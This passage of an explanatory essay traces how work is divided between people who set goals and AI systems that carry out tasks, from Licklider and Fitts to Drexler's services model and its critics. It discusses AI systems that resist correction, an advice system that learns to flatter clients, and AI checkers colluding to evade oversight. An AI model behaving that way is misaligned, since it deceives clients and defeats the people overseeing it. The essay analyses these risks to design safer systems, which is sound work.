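# Dividing labour between people who set goals and specialised machines that carry out tasks

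## What does it mean for people to set goals and machines to carry out tasks?

Engineers have long had to decide which parts of a job to give to people and which to machines, a problem they call function allocation. One approach, which goes back at least to the early years of digital computing, is for a person to set the goals and judge the results while a set of machine systems does the work in between. Part of its appeal is that none of the machines has to think as a person does.

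Suppose a woman in Leeds has to get herself and her father, who uses a wheelchair, to a wedding in Porto by Friday evening, for less than £600 and without changing planes. She types this into an assistant on her phone and adds that it may read her calendar but may not pay for anything until she agrees. The assistant sends one program to search fares, another to read the airlines' rules on wheelchairs and a third to check her calendar. It combines the results into a single itinerary, with a price and a brief explanation. The flight lands at seven, but she remembers that the family dinner starts at six, so she rejects the itinerary and accepts the next one.

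She is the goal-setter, the person or group that decides what the work should achieve and what counts as done. Each program is a task-executor, a machine system that carries out a bounded piece of work assigned to it. The assistant is an AI agent because it takes a series of actions towards an assigned objective and chooses the steps itself. It is also an orchestrator because it splits the job, gives the parts to other systems and combines what they return. An orchestrator need not be an agent, since a fixed script could also split the job.

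Her message is the specification, which states the task, the test for success (Porto by Friday evening), the limits (£600, one flight) and the permissions (the calendar but not the bank card). Verification means checking that the finished product does what she wanted, which may differ from what she wrote. The first itinerary satisfied every word of her message, but she rejected it because of a dinner she had not thought to mention. Some checks take seconds, such as reading an arrival time, while finding out whether a cheaper flight existed would mean repeating the search.

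### The same result by another route

A machine that carries out a task has to produce the result, but it need not resemble a brain. Aeroplanes get lift, thrust and control without the feathers or flapping of a bird. Similarly, the fare program can find the ticket a good travel agent would have found by comparing thousands of combinations of flights, which no travel agent would do. People can use it to book travel without settling whether it understands travel. Eric Drexler, an engineer who later described advanced AI as a collection of services, relies on this distinction when he defines an "AI service" by the task it performs, whatever is inside it.

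When a person does one thing well, other people infer a good deal about what else that person can do, because human abilities tend to come in familiar bundles. A machine that is free to reach the same result by another route gives much weaker grounds for that inference. An aeroplane, for example, flies faster than a swallow but cannot land on a branch. *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), mentioned a program that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. Even with such similar results, nobody would have concluded that the program could also do the students' history homework.

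In some jobs, the process is part of what people want. If the woman from Leeds has to give a speech at the wedding, the guests may well care that she wrote it.

### Licklider's partnership

Licklider's paper is the classic early statement of the division. He took the word symbiosis from biology, where it means two dissimilar organisms living in close union, and predicted something like it between people and computers. People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations. Computers would do the "routinizable work" that prepares the way for insights and decisions. This included turning hypotheses into models and testing them against data, running simulations, plotting graphs and answering questions. People would also handle very improbable situations and fill in wherever the computer had no suitable routine. The line between the two roles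 was slightly blurred, because the computer would make "elementary evaluations" of proposed courses of action whenever the data supported a formal statistical analysis.

His evidence that so much work could be made routine came from his attempt, in the spring and summer of 1957, to log what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on "getting into a position to think". In one case he needed to compare six experimental measurements of how the intelligibility of speech depends on background noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the figures comparable. He then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

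Licklider's log is weak evidence because it covers one man doing one job, and he hoped his pattern was not typical, though he feared it was. Another of his observations matters more for the division of labour than the 85 per cent figure. He wrote that his choices of what to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible. A machine that takes over that work therefore also changes which goals a person thinks worth trying, so setting goals and carrying out tasks are less separate than they look.

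Licklider also saw that the way people instructed computers would have to change. A computer program in 1960 specified each step and its order, whereas an instruction to a person usually names an aim and a way to tell when it has been achieved. Licklider wrote that instructions to computers "specify courses" while instructions to human beings "specify goals". He too used a journey as his example, pointing out that hardly anyone leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route. He described two ways in which a computer might come to accept goals. Programs could learn to devise their own procedures for reaching a stated end, or an operator could call up ready-made routines by name and string them together like words in a sentence. The assistant in Leeds combines the two, since it works out its own steps and many of those steps are calls to ready-made programs.

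Licklider, though, wanted the computer to help formulate the problem, turning up flaws and unexpected turns while the person was still working out what to ask. He was not proposing that people write down a goal and return later to inspect the result. He wrote that a user who can think a problem through in advance does not need symbiosis at all. The rejected itinerary shows why this help can matter, since the woman found out what her goal was partly by seeing an answer that missed it.

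Licklider did not expect this arrangement to last for ever. People would set the goals and supply the motivations "at least in the early years", but he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then thought exclusive to it. He conceded the distant future of "cerebration" to machines alone, without explaining who would then set the goals. A study group working on US Air Force problems had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most intellectually creative in human history.

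### Sorting work by who does it better

Licklider based his split on a general sense that people and computers have different strengths. Psychologists working on aviation had already tried to list the strengths of people and machines. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) advised the American board responsible for developing air navigation on which tasks to give controllers and pilots and which to give equipment. Their comparison of people and machines became known as Fitts's list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts.

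| People surpass the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
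| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and colleagues qualified their list by saying that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do, and that qualification has proved more accurate than the list's column of human strengths. Software now recognises faces and speech, infers general rules from large amounts of data, and can search and recall more text than any person could read. Anyone who justifies the human share of the work by human superiority has to revise the division each time a machine improves, and these revisions have mostly given machines more of the work.

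Neither column of Fitts's list includes goal-setting. The "judgment" on the list is the narrower ability of an experienced controller to handle an unfamiliar emergency by drawing on similar cases. In the economics of decision-making, "judgment" has come to mean working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be, as distinct from predicting which will occur. The woman in Leeds decides what the trip is for because it is her trip, not because she is better at deciding than a computer. Fitts's list compares abilities, so it has no bearing on that kind of reason.

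The report is also relevant to the other half of her role. It considered a system in which automatic equipment runs the traffic while people watch for trouble, and advised against it because people who sit inactive for long periods become bored and inattentive. It proposed that machines monitor people instead, with equipment that would stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The foreword warned that readers might dispute this. Reading a finished itinerary takes much less time than watching a radar screen all night, so the finding does not apply directly to her. It applies more closely to someone who supervises agents all day and whose approval is almost always the right answer.

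The most common complaint about Fitts's list is that it encourages engineers to replace people with machines. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reports the criticism that such lists give engineers a possibly mistaken justification for doing so wherever the machine is rated better. Cummings instead divides work by uncertainty. Automation suits well-rehearsed tasks with reliable sensors and clear feedback, and the human share grows as situations become more uncertain. For example, when an airliner lost its engines in 2009, the captain had to choose between ditching in the Hudson River and trying for a nearby airport. After engine failure, the flight-control system on that type of aircraft trims the plane and computes the ideal glide speed, which pilots find hard to hold by hand. The captain chose the goal and the system helped carry it out, within a few minutes and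 with no specification written in advance.

### Degrees of automation

Both Fitts's list and the errand so far treat each piece of work as belonging to one side or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles, where control passes back and forth between operator and computer, and proposed a scale of ten levels. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they meant it to counter the popular idea that a system either was automated or was not. In the wording that later became standard, the levels run as follows:

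1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then necessarily informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
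9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts on its own, ignoring the person.

The errand is at level 5 because the assistant proposes one itinerary and books it once the woman approves it. If she had written "book it unless you hear from me by noon", the errand would be at level 6. If she had given the assistant standing permission to pay, it would be at level 7.

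A single number hides a good deal, however. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages, namely acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. Placed on both scales at once, the errand looks roughly like this:

| Stage | What happens in the errand | Approximate level |
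|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Programs collect fares, wheelchair rules and calendar entries, which she sees only if she asks | 8 |
| Analysing it | The assistant compares the options and reports a line of reasons | 7 |
| Deciding | It suggests one itinerary | 4 |
| Acting | It books after she approves | 5 |

She controls the end of the process but very little of the beginning. If the fare program failed to look at flights from Liverpool, she would approve a choice without knowing those flights were missing. Parasuraman and colleagues warned more generally that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Instead of comparing fares, she writes constraints and reads proposals, and a person can be good at one of these and poor at the other.

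Neither scale covers where the purpose comes from, unless "decides everything" at level 10 includes it. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, came closer. One computer, an early orchestrator, deals with the human supervisor and coordinates many lower-level computers that do the tasks. The supervisor plans, gives commands, monitors, notices when a task has failed or finished, and steps in when necessary. Objectives enter the diagram from outside. Yet Sheridan also counted determining what is wanted among the supervisor's mental tasks, and was developing experiments on how people balance several objectives while controlling a vehicle. An operator who receives objectives from an employer and works out what they mean in practice is only partly a goal-setter.

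The trip to Porto is an easy case because its parts are separate and a mistake costs only a few hundred pounds. For larger jobs, the arrangement works only if someone can split the work into pieces that separate systems can do and that still fit together afterwards. A person must also be able to convey the goal, including unstated details such as the dinners, and check the result without redoing the work. Bainbridge (1983) found that automation itself creates a difficulty here, because designers tend to leave the operator responsible for the abnormal conditions the machine cannot handle. Licklider's phrase "early years" raises the question of whether people will keep setting the goals once machines can do that too. Even if they do, the role may change them. Fitts and colleagues worried in 1951 that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot would lose some skill at flying by hand.

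## How could many specialised systems do broad work without one general mind?

The assistant that planned the trip to Porto coordinated three small programs and was clearly not a general intelligence. Designing an aircraft or developing a drug takes far more kinds of knowledge. Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large enough set of task-executors could cover everything a general machine could do, as long as one of the tasks it covers is building new task-executors. He called such a set comprehensive AI services. Earlier writers on advanced AI had usually assumed that only a single, very capable machine could do work that broad.

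He based the report on documents he circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, so its examples are translation programs, image classifiers and Go players, not chatbots. In it he challenged a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which one machine becomes good at improving itself, gains general abilities and great power, and pursues some goal of its own across the whole world. Many open-ended goals would give the machine reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and resist correction, so a small mistake in the goal could be catastrophic.

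### A service in place of a mind

Drexler thought this scenario borrowed too much from biology. An animal is a separate individual that learns from its own experience, changes as it learns and has to stay alive from one task to the next. Engineers can build systems without any of these features. In his example of self-driving cars, a company with N cars on the road gathers experience N times as fast as it would with one car, and spreads the cost of training over all N. It trains a new version of the software centrally, tests it and sends it to the whole fleet, so every car gets better without learning anything by itself.

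A system can perform tasks competently without continuing to learn, though this is rare in people. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug. Colleagues would still call the scientist intelligent, because the scientist could still solve hard problems. Software developers deliberately separate competence from learning whenever they release a version of a program that does not change with use.

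A more abstract argument for the single agent starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of a "utility function", which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Many people discussing AI safety assumed that a system of such agents must amount to one big agent, pushing the world towards the outcome it rates highest. Drexler replied that the conditions are very easy to meet. A machine that does nothing meets them, and so does a machine that acts only once, since it makes no other choice that could be inconsistent with the first. A translation program takes in one piece of text, puts out another and stops. Giving it a deep knowledge of chemistry and history would improve its translations without giving it any aim beyond translating the current text.

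Several rational agents do not automatically form a single one. There is no standard way to combine their utility functions, and game theory shows that rational agents can reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. An analysis that treats them as one agent also misses that a person can put the same question to two rival systems and compare the answers. Drexler still thought that people could deliberately assemble services into an agent, and that this might also happen by accident.

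These arguments led him to define a service by its task. Software engineers already work this way when they specify what a component must accept and return, and let whoever builds it decide how it works inside. A service also needs a client, who may be a person or another program. However clever it is, an autonomous machine that pursues only its own ends has no client, so by this definition it provides no service.

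### Adding narrow abilities together

Drexler's main evidence that breadth can come from coordination is the ordinary company. A chemical firm can do things no employee could do alone, because it employs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. They can all train at the same time, since an organic chemist needs to know almost nothing about customer relations, and they can mostly work separately too. Running the plant takes managers who understand how the parts connect, but that knowledge overlaps only a little with the chemistry. Drexler expected the same pressures to shape AI, with high-level services using narrower ones.

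He also cited a translation network that Google researchers described in 2017. One component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few "experts", small sub-networks it picks from a pool of thousands. Although the experts all have the same design, during training they came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning. This supports the claim that dividing labour helps. But the experts are all part of one network, so it is equally good evidence that a single large system can divide the work internally.

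A collection also needs a way to find the right specialist for each job. Deep-learning systems commonly represent an image, a sentence or a product as a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that similar things get similar vectors. Drexler suggested doing the same for tasks and services. The vector for a task would reflect the kind of work (vision, planning, language), the subject, the form of the output and constraints such as how fast the answer must come. A common measure of the likeness between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

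$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. It is close to 0 for two random vectors in a space with many dimensions, so a value well above 0 is a sign of resemblance. To place a task, the system looks for the services whose vectors are nearest to the task's vector.

Drexler pictured each service as a tile covering part of a large floor of possible tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a service that nobody has built. When a request falls in a gap, it passes to a slower layer underneath, where a system trains a new service for that kind of task. If that fails, the request passes to a research system that searches for new designs, training methods and data. The first request of a new kind therefore takes more time, computing and examples than later ones. On this account, the system as a whole can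 be general without any single service being very broad, because there are layers under every gap that can develop the missing service.

This kind of lookup was already working when Drexler wrote. Researchers had matched photographs with recipes and questions with facts, and the retailer Alibaba was matching customers with products by the billion. These examples show that the method can run at great scale, but not that a task as loose as "find out why the bridge sways" has a useful position in a space of tasks. Drexler firmly claimed only that the picture makes sense, and he thought it would still help people think about broad ability if engineers found a better way to do the matching.

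### The service of building services

The bottom layers do the hardest work in this picture, because without them the collection covers only what people have already thought of. Drexler's case that machines could come to do this work too is a short syllogism:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible, step by step, to automate and speed up all human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research and development that machines cannot yet do are human tasks.
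3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research and development.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the opening premise, which Drexler adopts as a hypothesis for readers who "take advanced AI seriously". The argument does not establish when machines will take over tasks, or in what order. Drexler thought that fundamental innovations and decisions about where to direct automated searches would depend on human insight for some time. He also thought that partial automation deserved more attention than the distant prospect of full automation, because machines that test human ideas faster already speed up the research that produces better machines.

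Research and development is a set of tasks, so a set of services can perform it. Drexler describes a service for building services. It would model what people care about, interpret a request, suggest ways to meet it and ask for clarification. It would then develop and test a system, monitor it in use, assess user feedback and produce an upgrade. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, he says that "comprehensive" plays the same role in his framework as "general" does in artificial general intelligence (AGI). A person is generally intelligent partly because they can learn to do new things. The collection of services gains new abilities by building systems that have them, and the system that does the building need not change.

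This is why Drexler saw no need for an agent that rewrites itself. A machine must be good at developing AI before it can improve itself, and in the runaway scenario it reaches that point before it surpasses people at everything else. Its developers then own a powerful tool for building AI. They can apply it to separate jobs, such as designing training methods, tests or chips, and inspect what passes between them, or they can put the whole process inside one machine that works on itself. Drexler could find no practical advantage in the single machine, which would need all the same functions and the extra work of packing them together. Progress could be just as fast with separate systems, since each improvement to the technology helps to produce the next one.

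He also argued that developers who optimise a system hard for a bounded task strip out whatever does not serve the task, so the system's components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument holds only if the task is bounded and the developers' measure of success matches what they want.

Part of the case is true by definition, because Drexler can answer that a comprehensive set of services would include any job a general agent could do. He said that a critic who understands the model has to attack its feasibility or its coherence. The disagreement is therefore about whether separate services can work together as well as one integrated system, which critics doubt.

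### Designing a bridge

Drexler's fullest example is engineering design. He chose it because a good design system would be able to model the physical world, make plans and talk persuasively with people, which are the abilities people worry about in a superintelligent machine. He breaks the work into stages but doesn't specify a product, so suppose a town council wants a footbridge over its river.

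| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Where people choose or object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Speech, sketches, gestures, pictures of other bridges | An informal description of the bridge | The council says what it wants and corrects misunderstandings |
| Specification | The informal description | Technical objectives, limits and a general approach | The council revises these over several rounds |
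| Generating and testing | The specification and a library of earlier designs | Candidate designs, with simulated performance and scores | Usually nobody, though people set the criteria |
| Storing | New designs | Indexed entries in the shared library | Nobody |
| Screening and comparison | The best candidates and rival proposals | Options with their costs, risks and likely failures | The council chooses and regulators can refuse |
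| Use | The finished bridge | Records of faults, complaints and unexpected effects | Users object and the council orders changes |
| Upgrading | These records and advances in basic AI | A better design system | Developers decide what to release |

When specialised systems design a bridge for a council, no stage has the job of improving itself or of steering the world towards some preferred state. Human engineers already organise design in roughly this way, and a single agent that designed bridges would have to carry out the same steps internally, where the council could not see them. Drexler expected real systems to divide the work more finely, since designing a microchip has little in common with designing an aeroplane wing. He also treated the council's involvement as part of the product. A design team that did not consult the council would save some time but would probably deliver a bridge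 that did not meet its needs.

The moment of choice has a weakness, because a system that presents options can also influence which one people pick. Drexler traced this to the way developers score advice. Let *x* be a proposal together with the way the system presents it, *A* the event that the client accepts, and *V* the value of what happens. If developers score the system on results, it is maximising

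$$E[V\mid x]=P(A\mid x)\,E[V\mid A,x]+P(\text{not }A\mid x)\,E[V\mid \text{not }A,x].$$

Suppose a system is scored on the expected value of its advice to a town, and a refused proposal is worth 0. If it frankly presents a good bridge worth 10, the client accepts half the time, so the expected score is 5. If it presents a worse bridge worth 8 in a flattering way, the client accepts nine times in ten, so the expected score is 7.2. The system therefore learns to flatter. Drexler's remedy is to score advice on what would follow if the client took it, $E[V\mid A,x]$. The frank presentation then scores 10 and the flattering one 8, and the system gains nothing by persuading the client.

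The remedy has a gap, because whether a town accepts a pitch can depend on the town's circumstances. If only towns with firm riverbanks accept a certain pitch, that pitch will score well without being better advice. Drexler raised a different worry, that companies compete for users, and users may prefer a system that flatters them. The market would then reward the flattery that the scoring rule was meant to remove.

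Biomedical research shows why many people besides the client need a chance to object. A draft paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, described a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer, with nothing in the instruction to rule out kidnapping test subjects. Drexler answered that it would not be sensible to hand over cancer research as one task. The work consists of developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating money, managing projects and treating patients, and different systems could do different parts. Patients, doctors, rival researchers, regulators and legislators can already object at points in that process, and in many cases the law requires someone to ask them. A bad experiment would still be possible, but a plan for one would have to get past people and systems whose job is to look for it.

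### How people's wishes get in

The council does not have to formally define a good bridge. Drexler pointed out that nobody has formally defined translation either. Developers convey the task through examples of translated text, a way of scoring the output and limits on computing resources. Drexler expected that people would request new services in ordinary language, and that the service building them would ask questions and suggest features or limits the client had forgotten to mention.

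Those suggestions would draw on predictive models of human approval. Given a description of an action and its expected effects, such a model predicts how people would react. Drexler credited the idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who remarked that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. News, novels, court records, advice columns and sitcoms could serve as training material. Developers could also invite the public to invent cases that fool the model, then train it on its mistakes.

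An imperfect model can still be useful if it can identify when a person should be consulted. Drexler expected such models to be better at predicting that people will *care* about something than at predicting whether they will approve. Suppose that one design for the footbridge would close a towpath for a year. The model may predict with near certainty that residents will care about the towpath but be quite uncertain whether they will accept the closure. The system should then ask a person. When thousands of councils use the same service, one council's answer can improve the defaults for the rest, so each has to answer fewer questions.

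An approval model assesses only the effects that someone has predicted, so it could flag a plan whose intended result would appal people but would miss a side effect that nobody foresaw. For such side effects, Drexler relied on other systems that criticise plans beforehand and monitor the results, and on users who complain. He thought approval might be fairly simple to model for driving but intractable for projects with broad effects on society, where people disagree about what is good and about which of other people's preferences deserve respect.

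All this consultation takes time, which raises the worry that competitors will cut people out to move faster. Drexler answered by distinguishing three roles people might have in research and development. *Participation* means acting inside the process, so that the next step has to wait for a person. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results. *Monitoring* means watching things like information flows, resource use and the abilities of finished components, to step in when something looks dangerous. Only participation necessarily slows the work down. Drexler expected people to move from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating performance as automation advances, which is close to the goal-setter's role.

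He applied the distinction to basic research, meaning better algorithms, training methods and tools. He argued that such research can run fast because its products do not act on the world until somebody builds an application from them. Applications need far more human involvement, and he left their particular risks out of that discussion. He also left later experience to settle what the monitors should look for. His argument shows that monitoring from outside does not have to delay the research. Whether a person outside a very fast process could notice a problem in time is a harder question. Fitts and colleagues had already found reason to doubt that people stay vigilant when a machine does nearly everything correctly.

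### Forecast and advice

Drexler described his model on one slide as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive claim is that AI already develops in this way. In 2019 researchers were automating more and more of their own work and building products for particular tasks, such as recognising faces or steering cars. He saw no technical barrier that would force a change of course on the way to superhuman ability. The prescriptive claim is that developers should deliberately keep to this pattern, because separate, stable components are easier to test and some can check others. He considered it lucky that developers were already following the pattern he recommended, since people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures do not slow them down.

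If developers turn out to prefer large general systems, as much of the record since 2019 suggests, that weakens the forecast that they will build specialised ones but may make the advice to do so more urgent. Drexler did not expect specialisation to sustain itself. He thought someone would probably build a self-directed general agent unless others actively prevented it, simply because so many people want to see one.

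His list of risks begins with the possibility that a service able to build any AI system could also build a dangerous agent. He worried that such an agent could also arise unintentionally if services that interact closely began to behave as though they shared a purpose, and he asked for more research on the conditions that prevent this. He thought it possible, or even likely, that people would deliberately create adaptive agents with open-ended goals such as making money, and he called the problems they would raise particularly difficult.

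The remaining risks could arise without a rogue machine. Criminals and hostile governments could use the same services as everyone else. Lawful services could destroy jobs, businesses or privacy, and both the disruptors and their victims may have legitimate interests. Companies could also sell services that please people while harming them, as some addictive games already do. Drexler feared this problem might have no solution. He wrote in his preface that the services model makes the question of what machines might choose to do look relatively tractable, and draws attention to what people might choose to do with them. Dividing the work this way leaves the people who set goals with a great deal of power, whatever their goals are.

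### Proposing, assessing and carrying out

By early 2023, large language models, which produce text in response to a prompt, could do many tasks that Drexler had expected separate systems to do. In *The Open Agency Model*, he adapted his idea to these models. He noted that a model can generate many answers to the same request and that users throw most of them away, and he proposed organising large projects around this practice.

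A person states a goal as a prompt, and several models produce different plans. Other systems criticise and compare the plans. People use these assessments to choose one, and further systems carry it out in small steps under fixed schedules and budgets. Independent monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan. Drexler called this arrangement an open agency, using "agency" in the sense of an organisation, and contrasted it with a single agent that forms its goals, makes its plans and acts on them internally. In an open agency, plans have to be passed from the system that makes them to the systems that carry them out. People can therefore read a plan, at least to some degree, and reject it if it is poorly explained.

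He did not recommend this for everything, since one agent can play a board game or drive a car well. The model suits jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, which combine many skills over a long time and require someone to be accountable afterwards. It also works on a small scale. His example was travel planning, where the system's bounded task is to make the reservations. The assistant in Leeds would become an open agency with just a few competing itineraries and a separate critic.

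One reader who replied to Drexler's post asked whether such a slow process could compete with a hostile AI, or even find a place in the market, and what it added to the familiar idea of giving an organisation AI tools. The same reader pointed out that components might compete for bigger budgets even if each was well-behaved. Another reader suggested speeding up the process by having AI models of human preferences do the selecting. The system could then run in real time using perhaps ten to twenty times the computing power of a single model, which some firms might pay for to avoid a ruinous mistake. The first reader had taken the post to mean that actual people would make each decision. Every builder of such a system has to decide between these approaches, because replacing a person with a prediction of that person removes the delay but also the person's chance to choose something the model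 did not expect.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler summarised his position as "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity". This is compatible with very general machines, and Drexler wrote that large models of any ability could take any or all of the roles in the open agency model. A developer can therefore set up an open agency easily by giving one model different instructions for each role, but this somewhat weakens an argument Drexler made in 2019. He argued that AI systems checking one another would struggle to collude if there were many of them, with different training, different information and opposed objectives, since a single honest critic could expose the rest. He listed similarity, including shared histories and objectives, among the conditions that make collusion easier. Copies of one model share a history, so a developer who wants independent critics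 has to create differences on purpose, for instance by using models with different training or by showing each critic only part of the project.

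## Do the machines need to be specialised?

Several of the safety benefits Drexler hoped for depend on how a service is built, although he defined services by their tasks so that nothing would depend on this. A program that can only translate is unlikely to do harm outside translation, and its developers can test it on translation alone. Two programs that different teams built from different data are also unlikely to share a blind spot. These benefits become much less certain when one general model performs every task. Critics warned in 2019 that the technology would develop this way, and to a large extent it has.

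### Why critics expected one system to win

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a post on the blog Thinking Complete, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to Drexler's services model, which the two had discussed several times. He accepted that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman machine. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified system.

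Ngo doubted that complex work can be divided cleanly between services. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing. He could not see how a service for understanding ideas would pass that impression to a service for writing essays. A trained network may well divide the work internally, but Ngo expected engineers who insisted on parts with jobs people could name to do worse than engineers who let training find the parts. If any useful internal part counted as a service, so would each lobe of the human brain, and calling something a service would imply nothing about its safety.

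He also pointed out that people use the same faculties for nearly everything they do. If hundreds of services all have to read, reason and remember, it is more efficient to build those abilities once. An orchestrator must also combine the services for each new job. To do this well, it would need to understand the world broadly and follow a plan over a long period, so it might itself be the kind of general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

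The blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report. He compared services to the car, the crane and the gun, which separately do what one human body does, and saw no reason to write one program that both translated languages and played Go. But he had doubts about jobs with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, which takes the common sense that people gather from thousands of unrelated activities. Drexler answered that a system with such broad knowledge could still be a service. Alexander wondered whether agents might be easier to produce than services, since training in simulated worlds resembles the evolution that gave animals their drives. He also asked whether a system that does not choose what to look at next could keep up indefinitely with one that does.

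*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen later revised, argues that AI agents, which can act, would outperform "tool AIs", which only supply information, as a map application ranks routes and leaves the driving to the driver. Branwen expected agents to beat tools commercially because waiting for a person slows everything down. Branwen also expected agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can act can pick the most informative examples to learn from, decide how long to work on a problem, look things up and run an experiment when it lacks data. The essay includes a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, in which case it does exactly as well as the tool, and it does better wherever acting helps.

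Branwen's proof requires an agent that has enough data to learn when acting is useless and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. It also compares only how well the systems perform, not how much damage they do when they go wrong. Many of the "actions" Branwen describes happen inside the system. A translation network makes a choice in this sense when it concentrates on one part of a sentence, but it still only translates. Searching the web and running code, by contrast, turn a tool into an AI agent, and developers have given language models both abilities. Even so, an agent can have one small, bounded job, so Branwen's argument about whether systems will act does not settle whether they will be specialised.

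### A general model in a specialist's role

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. He thought its abstract picture still fitted, although he had not anticipated anything like language models. One general technology could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write computer code, and he concluded that "Generality facilitates specialization". A model with broad knowledge needs only some further training, or a paragraph of instructions, to take on a narrow job.

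He also wrote that language models had significantly but not decisively weakened his argument that combining every ability in one machine takes extra work. General agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and a model that can imitate all kinds of people could readily imitate a machine intent on conquest. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more useful or safer than a set of task-focused ones.

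Ngo's point about shared faculties has held up better than Drexler's original picture or Alexander's analogy with cars and cranes. Developers train one large model to read, reason and write code, then give copies of it different jobs. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a customer whose order has gone wrong. One agent diagnoses the fault. A second searches the customer's order history, which may run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and returns a summary of 50 to 100. The same Claude model runs both agents, and they differ only in their instructions, their tools and the material they work from. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, describes products from several companies that run multiple copies of a model in this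 way. It notes that many of these rely on elaborate prompts, and predicts that companies will start to train models for teamwork.

The word "specialised" now covers three things. Specialised training means developers trained the model itself on data for one kind of job. A specialised role is a set of instructions, such as "find the cheapest fare" or "look for errors in this plan". Specialised access means the surrounding software gives the system only certain tools, files and permissions. These kinds of specialisation achieve different amounts of what Drexler hoped for.

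| | Bounded scope | Easier testing | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised training | Strong if the model learned only one job, weaker if it began as a general model | Strong, because inputs and outputs have a fixed form | Strong if the checker learned from different data |
| Specialised role | Weak, because the model keeps all its other abilities | Partial, because there is a clear task to test but behaviour can change with the setting | Weak between copies of one model |
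| Specialised access | Strong over what the system can do, as long as the software enforces it | Partial, because testers have fewer possible actions to consider | Partial, because a checker can judge the work without seeing its author's reasoning |

The assistant in Leeds cannot buy a ticket without access to the bank card, however much it knows about payment systems. Telling it not to buy one gives less protection, because the model might not follow the instruction. Limiting access does not improve the quality of the work, though. A fare-finder with no card can still recommend the wrong flight, and a second copy of the same model may approve it for the same bad reason.

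One machine can also combine the three forms. A critic, for example, might run on a different company's model, have instructions to look for faults and be able to read the plan but not change it.

### One agent or a team

Even where a team of specialists is safer, few developers will build one if a single agent does the work better. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They kept the tools, prompts and total token budget the same and changed only how the agents were organised. An agent worked alone or in one of four kinds of small team. In an "independent" team, members worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In a "centralised" team, an orchestrator divided the work and checked it. In a "decentralised"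 team, the members debated. A "hybrid" team had an orchestrator and also let members message one another. The average success rates across the 260 combinations were as follows.

| Kind of task | One agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
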